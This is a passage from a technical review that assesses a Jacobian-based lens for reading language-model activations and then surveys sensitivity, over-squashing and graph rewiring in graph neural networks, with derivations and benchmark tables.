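$$\mathbb{E}[f'(h)] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(f(h), h)}{\mathrm{Var}(h)}.$$

The right-hand side is the slope of the best-fitting straight line. The same holds for vectors, so if the activations were Gaussian, the average Jacobian would give the best linear prediction of the model's future final-layer vectors.

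As Ostrow and colleagues point out in their objection, real activations aren't Gaussian, and a few components are far larger than the rest. When inputs aren't Gaussian, a function's average slope can differ considerably from the slope of its best-fitting line, even in simple cases. If $h$ is uniform between −1 and 1, the average slope of $h^3$ is 1, but the slope of the best-fitting line is 0.6.

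The derivation also treats the future output as a function of $h$ alone, although it depends on other positions too. Suppose the output is $h + c$, where $c$ comes from another position, both have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The derivative with respect to $h$ is 1, but regressing the output on $h$ gives a coefficient of 1.8, because the coefficient also includes the part of $c$ that $h$ predicts. The Jacobian and the regression coefficient can therefore differ even for Gaussian activations. This difference may be an advantage for the lens. Nanda argues that regression picks up whatever tends to accompany a concept, including its later consequences, while a Jacobian comes closer to isolating the concept itself.

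Yan and colleagues then asked which pairs of positions matter most in the average. They define the energy of a pair as the squared norm of its Jacobian block. In Qwen3-8B, a small fraction of pairs held most of the energy. These pairs mainly linked a position to itself or a neighbour, or involved one of a few positions with links to many others.

They rebuilt the lens using only the pairs with the most energy. Their score counts the combinations of layer and position at which an expected intermediate concept appears among the top ten tokens:

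| Pairs kept | Average over six tasks | Foreign-language prompts | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 18.71 | 40.07 | 16.58 |
| Top 50% | 18.60 | 38.53 | 15.58 |
| Top 20% | 22.14 | 48.40 | 16.35 |
| Top 10% | 22.00 | 47.38 | 15.78 |
| Top 1% | 16.45 | 31.56 | 13.26 |

Keeping only the top 10% to 20% of pairs raised the average score by about 18%, but didn't help with two-step questions, which provide some of the best evidence that models use lens directions. The score also rises when the same concept shows up in more places, even if the lens finds no new concepts. Yan and colleagues tested only readouts in one model, so it is unclear whether the filtered directions affect its answers more.

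### What a silent readout shows

A model may be using information even when the word for it is missing from the readout. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet to continue 11 passages with lines of a fixed width. It broke its lines at about the right place, which requires keeping track of their length, but almost no numbers appeared in the readout. Swapping any count in the forties for one in the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When they asked for the length of a line instead, numbers appeared at many positions, and in one example the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65.

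A word's presence in the readout doesn't show that the model is using the corresponding direction for the task at hand. While Sonnet read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the readout about equally often whatever the task. Swapping it for "French" changed which language the model named and which famous author it chose, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked.

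A concept can be missing for several reasons. It may have no single-token name, such as "prompt injection", which can appear only as two separate words. Its effects may cancel in the average, or it may influence the output without making the model likely to output its name. In a forum comment, Viswanath describes splitting concept vectors in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and injecting the part outside the J-space. The model's output was a denial that anything had been injected, but the injection still had causal effects.

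Uninformative readouts are especially hard to interpret in early layers. In roughly the first third of Sonnet's layers the readouts are mostly noise, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether there is nothing there to read or the lens fails to read it. The lens may be at least part of the problem. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a collection of lenses for open-weight models, includes a version that changes only the gradients, using the *RelP* rules. It reports cleaner readings in early layers with this version, although the model's activations are exactly the same. The architecture can matter too, according to *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), which studies models that run the same layers repeatedly. The lens is computed from the model's own derivatives, not trained on its outputs, so when it fails to carry over to such a model, the failure can reflect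 how the model works.

A concept's absence from the readout is more informative if the same lens finds the concept at the same layers when a task requires it. The line-length experiment meets this condition, so the missing count is good evidence that Sonnet wasn't holding the count in a form it could readily report, but not that the count was absent from the model. Gurnee and colleagues apply the same caution to safety monitoring, because a harmful behaviour that a model has practised enough might, like line-breaking, leave no trace in the readout.

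## Does low sensitivity explain poor performance, and does raising it help?

A network will fail if its output barely responds to an input the task needs. But most tasks need only a few of the possible connections between nodes, and many sensitivity measurements average over all of them. Raising sensitivity everywhere has improved accuracy on some tasks, left it unchanged on many and reduced it on others.

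Even if failing networks have low sensitivity, that may not be why they fail, and raising it may not make them more accurate. A deep network that never trained properly can have low sensitivity and low accuracy without one causing the other. If an extra edge makes a network more accurate, the cause may be something the edge changed other than sensitivity. Networks can also fail while their sensitivity is high, as GCN did in Neighbor Associative Recall.

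### What a good network ignores

Suppose a node has ten neighbours, each holding an independent random number with mean 0 and variance 1, and must output the first neighbour's number. If it outputs the sum of all ten, the output's derivative with respect to each number is 1 and the mean squared error is 9. Dividing the sum by 10 lowers each derivative to 0.1 and the error to 0.9, and no other scaling of the sum gives a lower error.

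Filtering the messages works much better. The network multiplies each message by a number between 0 and 1 before adding them up. If it multiplies the nine irrelevant numbers by 0.1, the total sensitivity falls from 10 to 1.9 and the error falls to 0.09. If it blocks them completely, the total falls to 1, which lowers the average sensitivity by 90%, and the error falls to 0.

Which inputs are relevant depends on the task, and it can be hard to tell from the graph or the labels. Researchers often test whether a network can use distant information on graphs where neighbours tend to belong to different classes, assuming that useful information must then be far away. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica give two counterexamples. In one graph, every edge joins nodes of different classes, but the classes differ in their number of neighbours, so a single layer that sums messages classifies every node correctly.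 In the other, nearly all neighbours share a class, but the class depends on whether a node is more than five steps from one particular node, so a network with only a few layers can't solve the task perfectly.

*Position* suggests that in real tasks the relevant information usually lies within a few steps of a node, and that classes often follow community boundaries, so messages across a bottleneck would add little. These are conjectures about typical datasets, and the paper calls for statistics that would test them.

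### When the task needs a distant input

For some tasks, low sensitivity guarantees failure. Suppose a network has to output $x_u$, which has variance 1 and is independent of all other inputs. Suppose also that the derivative of its output $f$ with respect to $x_u$ never exceeds $\varepsilon$ in size, with $\varepsilon$ below 1. For any fixed values of the other inputs, the error $x_u - f$ grows by at least $1-\varepsilon$ whenever $x_u$ grows by 1, so it can't stay near zero. It follows that

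$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(x_u - f)^2\bigr] \ge (1-\varepsilon)^2.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the error is at least 0.81. Always outputting the input's mean gives an error of 1, so this network is at best slightly better.

The argument requires the final output to have low sensitivity at every input. A later layer can amplify a weak hidden signal, but it also amplifies the other signals mixed with it. In the binary tree of depth 5, multiplying the root's average by 768 raises the derivative with respect to one leaf to 1, but it does the same for the other 31 leaves.

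In synthetic tasks, low sensitivity and poor performance tend to occur together. When Di Giovanni and colleagues had networks copy a label between distant nodes, the task was hardest on the graphs with the smallest sensitivity bounds. On the ring used by Mishayev and colleagues, gradients and accuracy fell together.

Low sensitivity may not explain failures on other distant-transfer tasks. In *Beyond Oversquashing*, Nagar, Lin and Levie (2026) tested networks on moving a noisy bump around a ring by a fixed angle. Their own architecture, Schrödinger GNN, multiplies the features by complex numbers that make a signal travel in a chosen direction. It reached a test loss of 0.0003, compared with losses between 0.61 and 0.93 for GCN, GAT and a version of Schrödinger GNN restricted to real numbers. GCN gives the neighbours on both sides of a node the same weight, so it may have failed because it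 couldn't favour one direction, even if enough of the signal arrived.

### A network designed from a sensitivity bound

In an ordinary graph network, each layer moves information by one step and also transforms it. Reaching a node 40 steps away therefore takes 40 rounds of transformation, through which gradients can vanish. Mathys and colleagues separate the two in their Linearized Graph Sequence Models (LGSM):

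1. For each node, the model computes a sequence of vectors. Element $k$ adds up the features at the far ends of all walks of length $k$, without any trained weights.
2. A state-space model, Mamba2, reads each node's sequence from start to end.
3. A feed-forward network transforms each element, and the model then mixes in the neighbours' preceding elements.
4. Further blocks repeat steps 2 and 3, and the last element gives the node's output.

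The length of the sequence determines how far information travels, while the number of blocks determines how much processing it gets. For $D$ blocks without the mixing step, and a memory that barely decays, Mathys and colleagues prove that

$$\lVert J_{vu} \rVert \le \gamma^D \sum_{k=0}^{L} \binom{L-k+D-1}{D-1} \left\lVert \frac{\partial s_v^{(k)}}{\partial x_u} \right\rVert,$$

where $s_v^{(k)}$ is element $k$ of node $v$'s sequence and $\gamma$ is a constant of the model. The binomial coefficient counts the paths from that element to the output.

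They conclude that the output stays sensitive to $u$ as long as one element of the sequence is, but an upper bound can't guarantee this. Path counts are also higher for nearby nodes. With four blocks and $L = 40$, element 0 has 12,341 paths to the output and element 40 has one. And the theorem assumes a fixed memory, while Mamba2 uses its input to compute how much to forget. The analysis is a good reason to try the design but doesn't prove that the design keeps sensitivity high.

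The bound does draw attention to the choice of sequence. Ordinary walks can step back and forth along the same edge, so they keep returning to nearby nodes. Mathys and colleagues instead use non-backtracking walks, which never immediately retrace an edge. On a large ring, a node has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ ten-step walks, and only one ends at the node ten steps clockwise. Only two of these walks are non-backtracking, one in each direction, so restricting the sequence to them raises that node's share of element 10 of the sequence from 1/1,024 to 1/2.

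They tested LGSM on ECHO, a benchmark for long-range tasks, and compared it with the benchmark's published scores for ten other architectures. The table gives mean absolute errors:

| Task | GCN | Best earlier score | LGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diameter | 3.83 | 1.01 | 0.86 |
| Eccentricity | 5.23 | 4.65 | 2.43 |
| Distances from one node | 2.10 | 0.121 | 0.076 |
| Charge on each atom (× 1,000) | 8.42 | 6.11 | 5.56 |
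| Energy of a molecule | 28.1 | 5.26 | 3.27 |

LGSM had the lowest error on all five tasks, but one earlier network was about 11% better at predicting charge when measured by mean squared error. LGSM was trained on a logarithmic form of that error.

Several other features of LGSM could explain its lead. Mamba2 is already a strong sequence model, and LGSM also has extra feed-forward networks and the mixing step. Mathys and colleagues therefore varied the sequence length while keeping four blocks and the same number of parameters. Longer sequences consistently gave better results on the eccentricity task. Model size can't explain this improvement, but a longer sequence also enlarges the receptive field. The graphs have diameters of up to 40, so a network with a short sequence can't reach some of the nodes it needs, and part of the improvement may come from reducing this under-reaching.

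The comparison of walks is more informative because both kinds of walk reach the same nodes. Non-backtracking walks gave better results at every length. This supports the idea that a distant node's share of the signal matters, although these walks also contain less repeated information.

Longer sequences and more blocks both improved performance on LRIM-16-hard, a dataset built to require interactions across the whole graph, but neither seemed to matter much on the Peptides tasks.

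### Rewiring on standard benchmarks

*Position* tested whether three rewiring methods improve accuracy on seven node-classification and four graph-classification datasets. SDRF and BORF use curvature to decide which edges to add or remove. EGP sends every second round of messages along an expander, a sparse graph in which all nodes are only a few steps apart. The networks had between 2 and 64 layers, with settings tuned separately for each depth. The table gives each method's best result at any depth, in per cent:

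| Dataset | Original graph | EGP | BORF | SDRF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 77.1 | 77.7 | 75.4 | 76.2 |
| Photo | 86.0 | 77.9 | 82.0 | 85.8 |
| Computers | 77.7 | 81.3 | – | 76.1 |
| MUTAG | 88.2 | 91.1 | 88.1 | 89.5 |
| ENZYMES | 60.6 | 50.2 | 58.4 | 50.3 |
| PROTEINS | 66.5 | 68.1 | 72.6 | 72.9 |
| Peptides-func | 60.7 | 42.9 | 59.7 | 56.7 |

On the other four datasets, no method changed the best result by more than two points. *Position* concludes that rewiring brings no consistent gain, and the table supports this, though it doesn't show that rewiring never helps. The 6.4-point gain on PROTEINS is large, while the 2.9-point gain on MUTAG amounts to about five of its 188 graphs. Picking the best of three methods also slightly favours rewiring.

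Tests at different depths suggest that the gains are rare because most of the information these tasks need is in nearby nodes. On Cora, GCN's accuracy falls from 77.1% with two layers to 31.9% with 16. GCNII, which feeds the original features back in at every layer, avoids this collapse, but it scores 76.3% with either two or 64 layers, so access to nodes up to 64 steps away doesn't improve accuracy. On Roman-Empire, a graph of words in a text, GCNII improves from 56.9% with two layers to 65.1% with four, then declines as more are added.

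*Position* also tested whether accuracy was related to the curvature of the original and rewired graphs, using two definitions of curvature. Higher curvature was associated with significantly higher accuracy on a few datasets under one definition, but on no dataset under both. This is weak evidence about sensitivity, because curvature is a poor proxy for it on many graphs. The experiments show that three common remedies often don't help, but they can't show that low sensitivity between relevant nodes is harmless.

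*Position* chose curvature partly because a Jacobian mixes the effects of the graph with those of the model. It still recommends looking for outliers in the Jacobian, since averaging over all nodes at the same distance can hide a single important node far away.

### Causal estimates of rewiring

Saber and Salehi-Abari try to measure directly how much rewiring reduces over-squashing. They start from a pair's share of sensitivity after $\ell$ layers, $\tilde S_{vu}(\ell)$, which they approximate by counting walks. They then fit an exponential curve,

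$$\tilde S_{vu}(\ell) \approx N_0\, e^{-k_{vu}\ell},$$

over depths from the graph's diameter to almost twice the diameter. If $k_{vu}$ is positive, they count the pair as over-squashed. A rate of 0.23 means that the share halves about every three layers. The prevalence of over-squashing in a graph is the fraction of pairs with a positive rate, and its intensity is the average of those rates.

To estimate the effect of a rewiring method $R$ on a dataset of $N$ graphs, they compute a summary $Y$ for each graph before and after rewiring and average the differences:

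$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[Y(R(G_i)) - Y(G_i)\bigr].$$

Each graph serves as its own control, so the comparison gives a sound estimate of how rewiring changes the summary, but not of how that change affects accuracy. To study that effect, Saber and Salehi-Abari correlate the differences with accuracy gains reported in earlier papers.

They studied five methods. DIGL rebuilds the graph by letting each node's influence diffuse and then keeping the strongest links. FoSR adds edges that connect the graph better as a whole, and GTR adds edges that lower total effective resistance. The averages for graph classification are:

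| Method | Prevalence, percentage points | Intensity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIGL | −40 | −0.13 | −5.6% |
| BORF | −2.4 | −0.036 | +1.2% |
| FoSR | −1.4 | −0.036 | +5.6% |
| SDRF | −1.3 | −0.010 | +1.4% |
| GTR | +0.2 | +0.017 | +4.8% |

DIGL reduced over-squashing by far the most and was the only method that lowered average accuracy. GTR made over-squashing slightly worse by this measure but raised accuracy almost as much as FoSR. Across datasets and architectures, larger reductions in the prevalence of over-squashing went with larger accuracy gains for FoSR (correlation −0.49) and BORF (−0.58), but there was practically no relation for SDRF.

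In node classification, by contrast, only 1.5% of pairs in Cora and 0.2% in Citeseer counted as over-squashed, and rewiring usually increased the measure. Accuracy sometimes rose anyway. On Cornell, a small network of web pages, BORF raised accuracy by 10.7% while the average decay rate rose from 0.009 to about 0.077.

Saber and Salehi-Abari conclude that rewiring helps when over-squashing is substantial and the correction is restrained. That may be right, but their measure has a problem because it records only whether a share falls with depth, not how large the share is. Since the shares always add up to one, some must rise whenever others fall. In the three-node path, the walk-based shares of $u$, $w$ and $v$ in the output at $v$ are 1/5, 2/5 and 2/5 after two layers, and 1/4, 5/12 and 1/3 after three. The share of the most distant node, $u$, rises, and only the share of $v$ itself falls.

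This may explain why IMDB and Collab, two of the densest datasets, have the highest intensities even though their average diameter is below two. Both describe collaborations between people. DIGL reduced both intensities almost to zero, as connecting every node to every other would. Each of the $n$ nodes would then have a share of $1/n$ at every depth, so the shares would not decay, but the graph would no longer contain any information about who worked with whom. With DIGL, accuracy fell by 2.9% on IMDB and 18.2% on Collab.

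Reported gains from rewiring can also come from something other than changes to the edges. When Saber and Salehi-Abari ran SDRF with its published settings on Citeseer and Cornell, it added no edges, and they attribute the published changes in accuracy to other settings. Attali, Pernelle and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Rewiring in GNNs to Mitigate Over-Squashing and Over-Smoothing*, recommend controls that would expose such cases. They suggest first checking how far away the relevant information is likely to be, then comparing each method with the same number of random edits and with a model that ignores the graph.

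### Routing a signal to its destination

Two proposals from 2026 replace the average over all pairs with something more selective. Nagar and colleagues measure whether a signal arrives where the task needs it. They choose a node feature to serve as a location, such as a person's age in a social network, and treat the squared size of the signal at each node as the probability of finding it there. The signal then has a mean location $m$ and a variance $V$. For a target location $r$, their routing measure is

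$$\frac{V_{\text{after}} + (r - m_{\text{after}})^2}{V_{\text{before}}},$$

and lower values are better. Suppose a signal on a line is split evenly between positions 0 and 2, so its variance is 1, and the target is 9. If the network moves the signal to positions 8 and 10, the measure is 1. If it leaves the signal in place, the measure is 65. If it spreads the signal evenly over positions −8 to 10, the mean stays at 1 and the measure is 94, although some of the signal now reaches the target.

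Nagar and colleagues argue that standard networks built from graph filters increase the spread without moving the mean location. Schrödinger GNN can move the mean, and in a theoretical analysis its derivative at the destination is exactly 1, but that analysis assumes the network has already found the right destination and settings.

Besides the ring, they tested the network on 13 benchmark datasets:

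- On four graph-classification datasets, with equal depth and parameter counts for all networks, it scored highest on each. On three of them its lead over the standard networks was about one point or less, with standard deviations of about three to six points.
- On five datasets where neighbours often differ in class, it was best on three and second on two.
- On the Long Range Graph Benchmark, it was best on Peptides-func, second on two tasks and third on the other. On VOCSuperpixels, where measured ranges give better evidence that distance matters, GPS was clearly ahead, with a score of 0.388 to 0.351.

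On VOCSuperpixels, pieces of the signal moved further across trained layers in Schrödinger GNN than in GCN. The distances were measured along location features that the network had learned, so the movement doesn't show that the signal went where the task needed it. The routing measure requires a known target, which the ring task supplies but ordinary benchmarks don't.

### Weighting pairs by demand

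Wang and Ren (2026), in *Pair-Centric Graph Rewiring for Over-Squashing via Optimal Transport-Guided Communication Alignment*, give each pair of nodes a shortage score:

$$\text{shortage}(u,v) = \frac{d(u,v)^p}{s(u,v) + \varepsilon}.$$

The numerator, called demand, is the distance between the nodes raised to a chosen power $p$. The support $s(u,v)$ is the probability that a random walk from $u$ is at $v$, averaged over steps 1 to $K$. The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. In the three-node path with $K = 2$ and $p = 1$, the end nodes have a distance of 2 and a support of 1/4, so their shortage is about 8. From an end node to the middle node, the distance is 1 and the support is 1/2, so the shortage is about 2.

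Support is an upper bound on a normalised Jacobian, at least when a node's new vector depends only on the messages it receives. Wang and Ren's rewiring method, PairAlign, adds edges that reduce the largest shortages. To avoid using all its edges on the same few pairs, it uses optimal transport, which matches supplies to demands at the lowest total cost.

Tests on 17 datasets, with two architectures for each, compared PairAlign with other rewiring methods. PairAlign had the best average rank for both architectures in all three groups: ordinary node classification, graph classification, and node classification where neighbours often differ in class. With GIN, PairAlign raised accuracy on ENZYMES from 31.3% without rewiring to 44.5%. These results are better than most rewiring methods achieve, but they don't show that demand was the reason, because the demand score contains no information about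 the task. A distant pair gets a high score even if neither node is relevant to the other.

Wang and Ren's tests on MUTAG show that a larger reduction in shortage does not always improve accuracy. Doubling the usual number of added edges increased the reduction in shortage from 19% to 25%, but average accuracy fell. In another test, removing the optimal-transport term hardly changed the reduction in shortage, from 48.6% to 48.3%, and almost as many of the worst-served pairs gained support, but accuracy dropped from 82.6% to 77.7%. A simple method that picked edges one at a time reduced shortage by only 16%, yet reached 78.3% accuracy.
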